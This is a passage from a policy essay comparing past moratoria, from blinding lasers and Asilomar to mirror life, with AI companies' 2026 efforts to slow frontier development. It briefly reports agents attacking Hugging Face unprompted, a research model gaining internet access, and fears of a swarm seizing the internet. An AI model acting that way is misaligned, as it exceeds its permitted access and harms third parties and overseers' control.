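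Ten states also wanted to prohibit production of the weapons. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol bans only use and transfer. It has no inspectors, and the conference did not adopt an Austrian proposal that states merely consult each other about compliance. The Pentagon nevertheless cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that month.

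The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before being deployed on the battlefield. This is a slight overstatement, because they may already have been used in the Gulf War. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC itself considered an American soldier, blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, one of the first known victims. The ban still came before armies had bought the weapons in large numbers, which is probably what mattered.

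### Why lasers were easier to ban than mines

The usual explanation is that blinding lasers had little military value, few companies had invested in them, and negotiators could define them clearly. The US Army did see enough value in its laser to develop and test it, but no army yet depended on such weapons, and governments could keep the lasers they valued most. The definition was clear mainly because the negotiators left out so much. Doswald-Beck notes that a laser fired at someone using binoculars would blind the person without damaging the binoculars, yet a government might try to excuse this as an attack on equipment.

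Anti-personnel mines were a much harder case because armies around the world already had them. The same conference was supposed to tighten the rules on mines, but according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the conference completed only its work on lasers. The work on mines remained unfinished even though the ICRC and nearly seventy non-governmental organisations had followed or contributed to the proceedings.

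Canada then moved the negotiations on mines out of the CCW and into a forum where no state had a veto. The result was the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which completely bans anti-personnel mines and had the ICRC's strong support. The United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025, five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice of withdrawal because they feared a Russian attack.

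A mine treaty can do much good without the major powers, since every country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer. A pause in AI development would do much less good if the leading company stayed out, so a broker could get the willing companies to agree to a strong text and still achieve very little.

### Autonomous weapons and the vote in November 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds, those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC also wants restrictions on the rest, such as limits on where and for how long they can operate.

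In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A year and a half later, Spoljaric wrote in *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025) that there had been some progress. The ICRC pointed out that 164 states had supported a UN resolution on these weapons. In August 2026 the two leaders repeated their appeal and said that the risks had grown. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned that such weapons were already in use and spreading fast.

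The CCW's members met in Geneva that November for another review conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

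The text weakened over the week. Løvold (2026) followed the changes closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, although he works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and relied partly on reports from a closed meeting. A proposed "protocol" became "an instrument", which need not be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

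Under the final decision, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. For those who wanted a treaty by 2026, the ICRC's description is more accurate, because the deadline passed before negotiations had begun.

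ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that 128 countries have ratified the convention and that any one of them can block a decision. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. For six AI developers, the figure would be 94 percent. Unanimity is therefore easier to reach in a small group if each developer is as easy to persuade as a typical state. But the states that resisted in Geneva were among those with the most to gain from the weapons, and every frontier developer is in the same position with AI.

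The CCW also worked by consensus in 1995, when it banned blinding lasers, so the voting rule does not explain why that ban succeeded and efforts to ban autonomous weapons have so far failed. In 1995 the main opponent, the United States, changed its policy before the conference opened. The ICRC had medical evidence of a specific injury, and the Pentagon could satisfy its critics by giving up one product. Engineers can add autonomy to many weapons, often through software, and armies at war value it highly, so better expert meetings would probably not have produced a ban.

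### The committee and AI companies

The ICRC's prominent work on AI concerns its use in war and mainly addresses governments. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) is typical in asking states to make rules on autonomous weapons. The committee also deals with technology companies. In 2023 an advisory board it had set up made recommendations to them on protecting civilians from digital threats during armed conflict. This is a natural extension of its mandate, because a company whose services support an army can endanger civilians who use the same services.

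Overseeing limits on how fast companies train AI models, or on what the models can do, would fall outside the committee's treaty mandate. A race between companies would also not meet the first of the four conditions that the committee adopted after 1962, unless it created a danger of nuclear war. The committee could change its own policy, as it did when it offered to inspect ships, but governments that admit its delegates to their prisons might trust them less if the committee also policed a strategic industry.

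The ICRC can campaign against a weapon and remain neutral between two armies because the ban it proposes applies equally to both. A limit on AI training would seldom affect developers equally, since a company that had just finished a large training run would lose less from a pause than one about to start. Campaigning for such a limit could therefore compromise the ICRC's neutrality. The ICRC could more easily lend its experience to a specialist body, for example by advising on confidential reporting or bringing medical and technical experts together to document a particular harm, as it did with lasers.

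## Scientific academies and research moratoria in biology

When biologists tried to hold back dangerous research, the rivals were laboratories competing for discoveries, prizes and patents, whereas popes and Red Cross delegates dealt mainly with governments. This makes biology the closest historical match to competition between AI companies. Scientific academies had little control over nuclear weapons, but in biology their own members often did the work that needed to stop.

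### The laboratory that stopped first

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, and the laboratory gave up the experiment.

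The decision hurt Berg's group, as Yi (2025) shows in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), got joined DNA to copy itself inside bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost the race to clone genes. Cohen and Boyer later received the patents.

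Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to raise safety objections, so this team's experiment differed from the one Berg had refused to do. But Time's *Doomsday* reported that other molecular biologists were rushing to isolate enzymes and other materials for recombinant work. Because Berg's laboratory had stopped alone, it lost its lead without slowing the field.

### The 1974 moratorium

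Boyer announced the first results in June 1973 at a private meeting of about 140 biologists. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy handed the problem back to the biologists by asking Berg to lead a committee. The committee met in April 1974 and wanted an international conference the following February. But some experiments its members feared, such as joining herpes DNA to DNA that multiplies in bacteria, were imminent, so they decided to ask for a pause first.

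*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a committee's letter published in *Science* on 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. Scientists could still clone other animal genes, though the committee asked them not to do so "lightly". The committee admitted it had little evidence of actual danger.

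Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation was discovered. But an academic would have gained little by cheating secretly, because scientists get credit by publishing. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how the model was trained.

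### Asilomar and the guidelines

On 24 February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers and sixteen journalists also attended. Most of the scientists agreed that research should resume under strict conditions, which the organisers set out in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

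The main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. Experiments with minimal risk needed only ordinary precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. High-risk experiments required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The organisers expected to revise the risk levels as they learned more.

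This scheme turned an argument about whether to allow the research into many smaller ones about precautions. Both scientists who opposed a ban and those who feared an accident could accept it. It also made violations easier to recognise, since an inspector can check whether a laboratory has an air lock.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in July 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

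### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974. No reliable count is available, but every successful experiment the letter cites had at least one of the eleven signatories as an author. The signatories therefore included most of the people who could have broken the moratorium. A comparable AI letter would need the signatures of the people who run the leading laboratories.

The NIH also funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in American laboratories and could withhold support from anybody who ignored its guidelines. The Academy had no such power, but it supplied a committee whose advice the NIH could adopt without appearing to take sides between laboratories.

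The moratorium was also short, with only seven months between the letter and the conference. Scientists knew from the beginning that a meeting would reconsider it, so a laboratory that held back could expect to resume before falling far behind. Self-regulation had a political benefit too, since federal, state and local legislators proposed controls during the 1970s and, according to the National Library of Medicine, none became law.

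The burden fell unevenly. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter after completing the experiments that made them famous. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow, who served on one of the conference's working groups, later complained that people who worked with microorganisms faced the strictest prohibitions, and recalled that virologists had strongly influenced the discussions. An academy that asks experts to draft a standard will usually have to include some of the competitors, who know which rules would hurt their rivals most.

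### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer but did not. Signer, an MIT biologist, wanted to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit from it. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Meselson's presence would have improved the discussion of that threat.

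Critics have called the conference technocratic ever since. Its narrow agenda probably helped 150 scientists agree in less than four days, and they had real authority on laboratory safety. But the people who would live near the laboratories had no say in how much risk to accept. The conference also left out biological weapons, so it did nothing about the Soviet Union, which worked on them in secret despite an international ban.

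Leaving out commerce caused trouble sooner. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. An internal Stanford memorandum recorded concern about how this would look when the university's scientists were telling others to "go slow". Robert Helling, who had worked on one of the original experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent for safety by requiring companies to follow the NIH guidelines, which did not otherwise apply to privately funded research.

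Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. It soon received $100,000 from investors and joined a race to clone the human insulin gene. In early 1977 a UCSF team in the same race used a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The researcher responsible apparently thought it was approved, but Yi reports that the team discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

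Genentech won the insulin race in 1978 by building an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines mainly concerned unknown fragments of natural DNA, so a synthetic gene avoided the most burdensome restrictions. One of the scientists later said the controversy had changed the company's plan. The rules had pushed a commercial competitor towards a safer method. Rules for AI might also push companies towards safer methods if they restricted a specific dangerous practice and left companies another way to make money.

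### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. Scientists again held private discussions, published a call for restraint and then organised a conference. *Trust in Science* compares this sequence with the events of 1974–75.

The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the international summit on human genome editing in Washington in December 2015. The organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing in patients until the risks were better understood and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) called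 this a moratorium in effect. Laboratory research could continue, and scientists would revisit the question regularly.

These conditions for ending the restraint were much less clear than those set in 1974. A committee can judge whether weakened bacteria survive outside a laboratory, but nobody can say when society has reached a broad consensus, so one scientist could wait indefinitely while another claimed that the conditions had been met.

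In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several foreign scientists had known about the project, and some had advised against it, but none had made it public, and the academies had given them no obvious place to report it.

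Chinese investigators found that He had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. The Chinese Academy had taken part in the 2015 summit, but that did not stop a scientist in its own country, and the state had to punish him.

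The position of the academies has also shifted. The organisers in Hong Kong condemned He Jiankui's work but suggested it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. After the third summit, which about 400 people attended in London in March 2023, the organisers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", as the Center for Genetics and Society reported in *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*. The hosts were British and American academies and The World Academy of Sciences, according to the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), and did not include a Chinese academy.

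National law now provides much of the restraint on heritable human genome editing. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which opposes the practice, cites prohibitions in many countries, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty. It also objects that a small but vocal group of scientists and bioethicists wants to go ahead.

Industry has mostly supported holding off on heritable editing. In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field, including its companies, called for a ten-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). These companies treat existing patients and would gain little from edited babies, while a scandal could damage their business. Others see an opportunity in heritable editing. Preventive, an American company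 that studies it, raised about $30 million in 2025. In June 2026 Knoepfler cited new work on human embryos at Columbia University as a reason for a temporary moratorium, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*.

### Whether one breach is a failure

The 2015 agreement has held fairly well for one with no inspectors. He Jiankui's experiment publicly broke it, but there is no well-documented case of another scientist following him. The breach harmed a few families and the field's reputation, and gave him no lasting advantage over his rivals. Colleagues condemned him, and his prison sentence gave anyone with similar plans a reason to stop.

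The same level of compliance could still allow a disaster with another technology. Suppose 100 laboratories can do something forbidden, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing it in a given year. On average there will be one violation a year, and the chance of at least one in any given year is 63 percent. Compliance of 99 percent prevents nearly all the harm if each violation harms only the people directly involved, but if a single violation can cause a global catastrophe, the agreement will probably fail within a year.

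AI restraint could resemble either case. A company that released one model without an agreed safety test might do limited damage, but a secret training run could give one developer a lead that ends the agreement. A broker would need to know which kind of breach it was trying to prevent before deciding how much verification was necessary.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. Nobody can build one yet, and most estimates put that ability ten to thirty years away.

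Funders encouraged work on mirror life until recently. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026), and Chinese and European funders supported related work. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They asked funders to declare that they would not support such work (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024).

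Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a new Asilomar conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed that year, and Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations.

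By 2026 several American funders had refused to fund attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, the British government's research funding body, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Ireland's article quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Policy was still at an early stage that November, when RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

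Agreement is stronger on the final step than on the steps before it. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, which makes mirror proteins. It could help manufacture drugs, but it would bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if scientists never put it in a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should be well short of a bacterium, because otherwise even a small violation would put the world at risk (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). By contrast, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued at a 2026 panel for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*).

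Reports also conflict about China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (Anderson, 2026) says that the leading Chinese scientist in the field did not want to stop. Both may be right if he opposes making mirror bacteria but wants to keep working on mirror molecules. Anderson's newsletter is weak evidence, but the question matters because one well-equipped laboratory that continued could make everyone else's restraint much less valuable.

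Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several antibiotics should still work. *Mirror Life* places the warning in a series of biological scares, starting with recombinant DNA, in which the feared disaster never happened. That history is a reason to make moratoria easy to revise, as the NIH guidelines were. It is weaker evidence about the risks of mirror bacteria, because scientists could study recombinant organisms under containment and relax the rules gradually. At a British government meeting in January 2025, by contrast, experts noted that many of the risks of mirror life would remain unclear unless somebody created it. Fady's organisation is paying for safer experiments on immune responses and antibiotics, which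 could settle part of the argument.

### Funders and the price of abstaining

Academies' advice has had the most force when research funders adopted it. The NIH could make Asilomar's recommendations a condition of its grants. He Jiankui raised his own money, so no funder could stop him. The US government does not fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, so it cannot use grants to influence the privately funded companies working on heritable editing.

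Mirror life is still expensive to create and far from commercial use, so refusing grants may be enough to prevent it for now. If it becomes cheaper, other controls will be needed. One proposal is to limit the length of mirror DNA that manufacturers may sell, so that researchers could buy a few genes but not most of a genome. This would require checks on a small number of suppliers instead of every laboratory.

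Scientists gave up little by holding back in all three cases, at least at first. In 1974 laboratories gave up two types of experiment for seven months, and nearly two years passed before Genentech received its first investment, of $100,000. Discipline weakened once the race for insulin had begun. Most gene therapy companies lose nothing by avoiding embryos, but Preventive already has $30 million behind it, 300 times Genentech's first investment before inflation. With mirror bacteria, scientists gave up grants of a few million dollars and kept the more promising work on individual molecules. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that built them a strategic advantage.

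AI developers would give up far more than biologists did. A single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the model it produces is the company's main product. Biologists could renounce dangerous mirror bacteria and keep the useful mirror molecules, but the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. No single institution funds most frontier AI companies the way the NIH funded gene-splicing research, so an academy that drafted limits would need governments, investors or suppliers of computing power to enforce them.

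## AI companies' own attempts to agree on a slower pace in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies tried to slow down without waiting for an academy or other outside body to draft limits. Their chief executives publicly agreed on this aim within a day in September. By early December two companies had paused some of their work for a few weeks at a time, but no rivals had announced a binding agreement to slow down together.

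### From a promise to pause to a request for help

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company formerly committed to unilaterally pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

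On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), without that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). Semafor cited an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

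A developer in an assurance game would reason this way, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would give the same explanation. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, when software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signers, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed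 that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

The US government could already delay a single company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' findings had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The letter's signers wanted a way to slow all the leading developers at once. The day after it appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

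### What the leaders asked for in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had greatly accelerated progress since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

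He addressed three requests to different parties:

- He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic adopted this step unconditionally and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He said that some of this coordination would need government support because it was legally difficult.
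- He asked the United States and other democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei called for a slower pace but did not ask anyone to halt training. Altman answered that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

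Berkowitz described the laboratories' new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". The one specific thing Anthropic and OpenAI promised that day was to admit evaluators, who can check whether a company is slowing down but do not make it do so. The companies agreed quickly, partly because nobody had yet said how much any of them would slow down.

### How far the companies slowed down on their own

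OpenAI interrupted its work twice. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company had found that a research model had gained limited internet access, which gave it an urgent reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

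Anthropic announced its measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed its next system's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January.

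| Measure | Length | What rivals must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Nothing |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days | Nothing |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Nothing |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research | 14 days per model | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days per model | Obey the same law |

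The last two rows suggest that Anthropic might accept roughly 46 to 76 more days of restraint per model if its rivals had to match it. The Straits Times linked the shorter wait to pressure from investors to release new models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had fallen below the offer price for a time. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait and would extend the pretraining delay if its safety work was not ready by January.

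These waits delay progress by less than their length, because research continues with the older model. If a new model would double the speed of research, a company that waits 14 days before using it does work that the new model could have done in seven, and so falls seven days behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the capabilities that worry him. Six waits of 14 days would then delay those capabilities by about 42 days, and six waits of 90 days by about nine months.

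Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, even his longest proposed wait would not provide that much time by itself. It might still be useful if it gave evaluators time to find a serious fault in a model before that model helped design the next one.

In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic let an outsider publish this finding even though it strengthened the case for limiting Anthropic's own work.

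### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has forbidden companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade since 1890. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing, because reduced supply hurts customers in similar ways. An agreement to develop better models more slowly could look like a limit on output. A company that decides on its own to slow down faces much less legal risk. The law therefore permits Anthropic's 14-day wait but casts doubt on a promise to wait 60 days if OpenAI does the same. This is a problem because rivals in a race find conditional promises the easiest to make.

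In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended a slowdown agreement by saying that racing was too dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance of defending a shared safety test, which could make their products more reliable without preventing anyone from improving them.

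On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis by ChatGPT that rated the comparison between a slowdown and output limits as the strongest part of the case and harm to consumers as the weakest. That reading is reasonable, since the subscribers had had less than a week to be harmed by the alleged agreement. The executives' public support for the same idea is also weak evidence that they made a deal. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives away from their rivals.

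Companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law without much success. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies wanted an exemption that Law360 described as broad, and the Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior American official was more open and wanted to hear details before judging any collaboration (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

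An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed to European law. Constantin points out that they have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver.

Many lawyers think the companies exaggerate their need for an antitrust exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower or coordinated release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

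The guidance could come soon, because the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The critics are most persuasive about shared tests and incident reports. An agreement meant mainly to delay better products is much harder to defend, so Amodei's second request probably does need government help.

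### Whether a third party changes the legal position

An illegal agreement between competitors is still illegal if they reach it through a broker. American courts call this a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Apple for organising an agreement on e-book prices among publishers, even though Apple was not a publisher. A church or academy would not have Apple's profit motive, but if it told each developer what the others were willing to give up, a court could treat those messages as evidence of an agreement.

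This is a particular problem for the confidential mediation that Hörner and colleagues found effective in theory, because in a commercial dispute their mediator would act much like a hub. The Holy See's sovereign status might protect it from a lawsuit but would not protect the companies.

Other forms of brokering carry less risk. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition between them. A moral institution could therefore host companies while they draft a bill to propose to Congress. It could also publish a standard for each company to adopt or reject separately, or check promises that companies made individually. Companies with a more ambitious plan could first ask the Justice Department whether it would object.

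### The White House as convener

On 29 September President Donald Trump brought technology leaders together and obtained an accord that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

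Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The accord's vague reference to future laws leaves room for stricter rules, but Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

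At the meeting, the companies had a host with more power over them than any church or academy, and they agreed on audits rather than a slower pace. This counts against the view that they mainly lack a host. But even if they had wanted to promise each other to slow down, the president was unlikely to help them, because he treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A less powerful host that wanted restraint might have put slowing down on the agenda, though it could not have offered the companies legal protection.

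### Distrust of the companies' motives

In late November Sacks called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to serve itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had raised a related concern in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had recently become profitable and was about to go public. He did not think the industry should police itself.

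The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost an established developer. But Anthropic's own version of the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would restrain whichever company was ahead and give followers time to catch up. Anthropic would have little reason to propose such a law to protect its lead, unless it expected to lose the lead soon.

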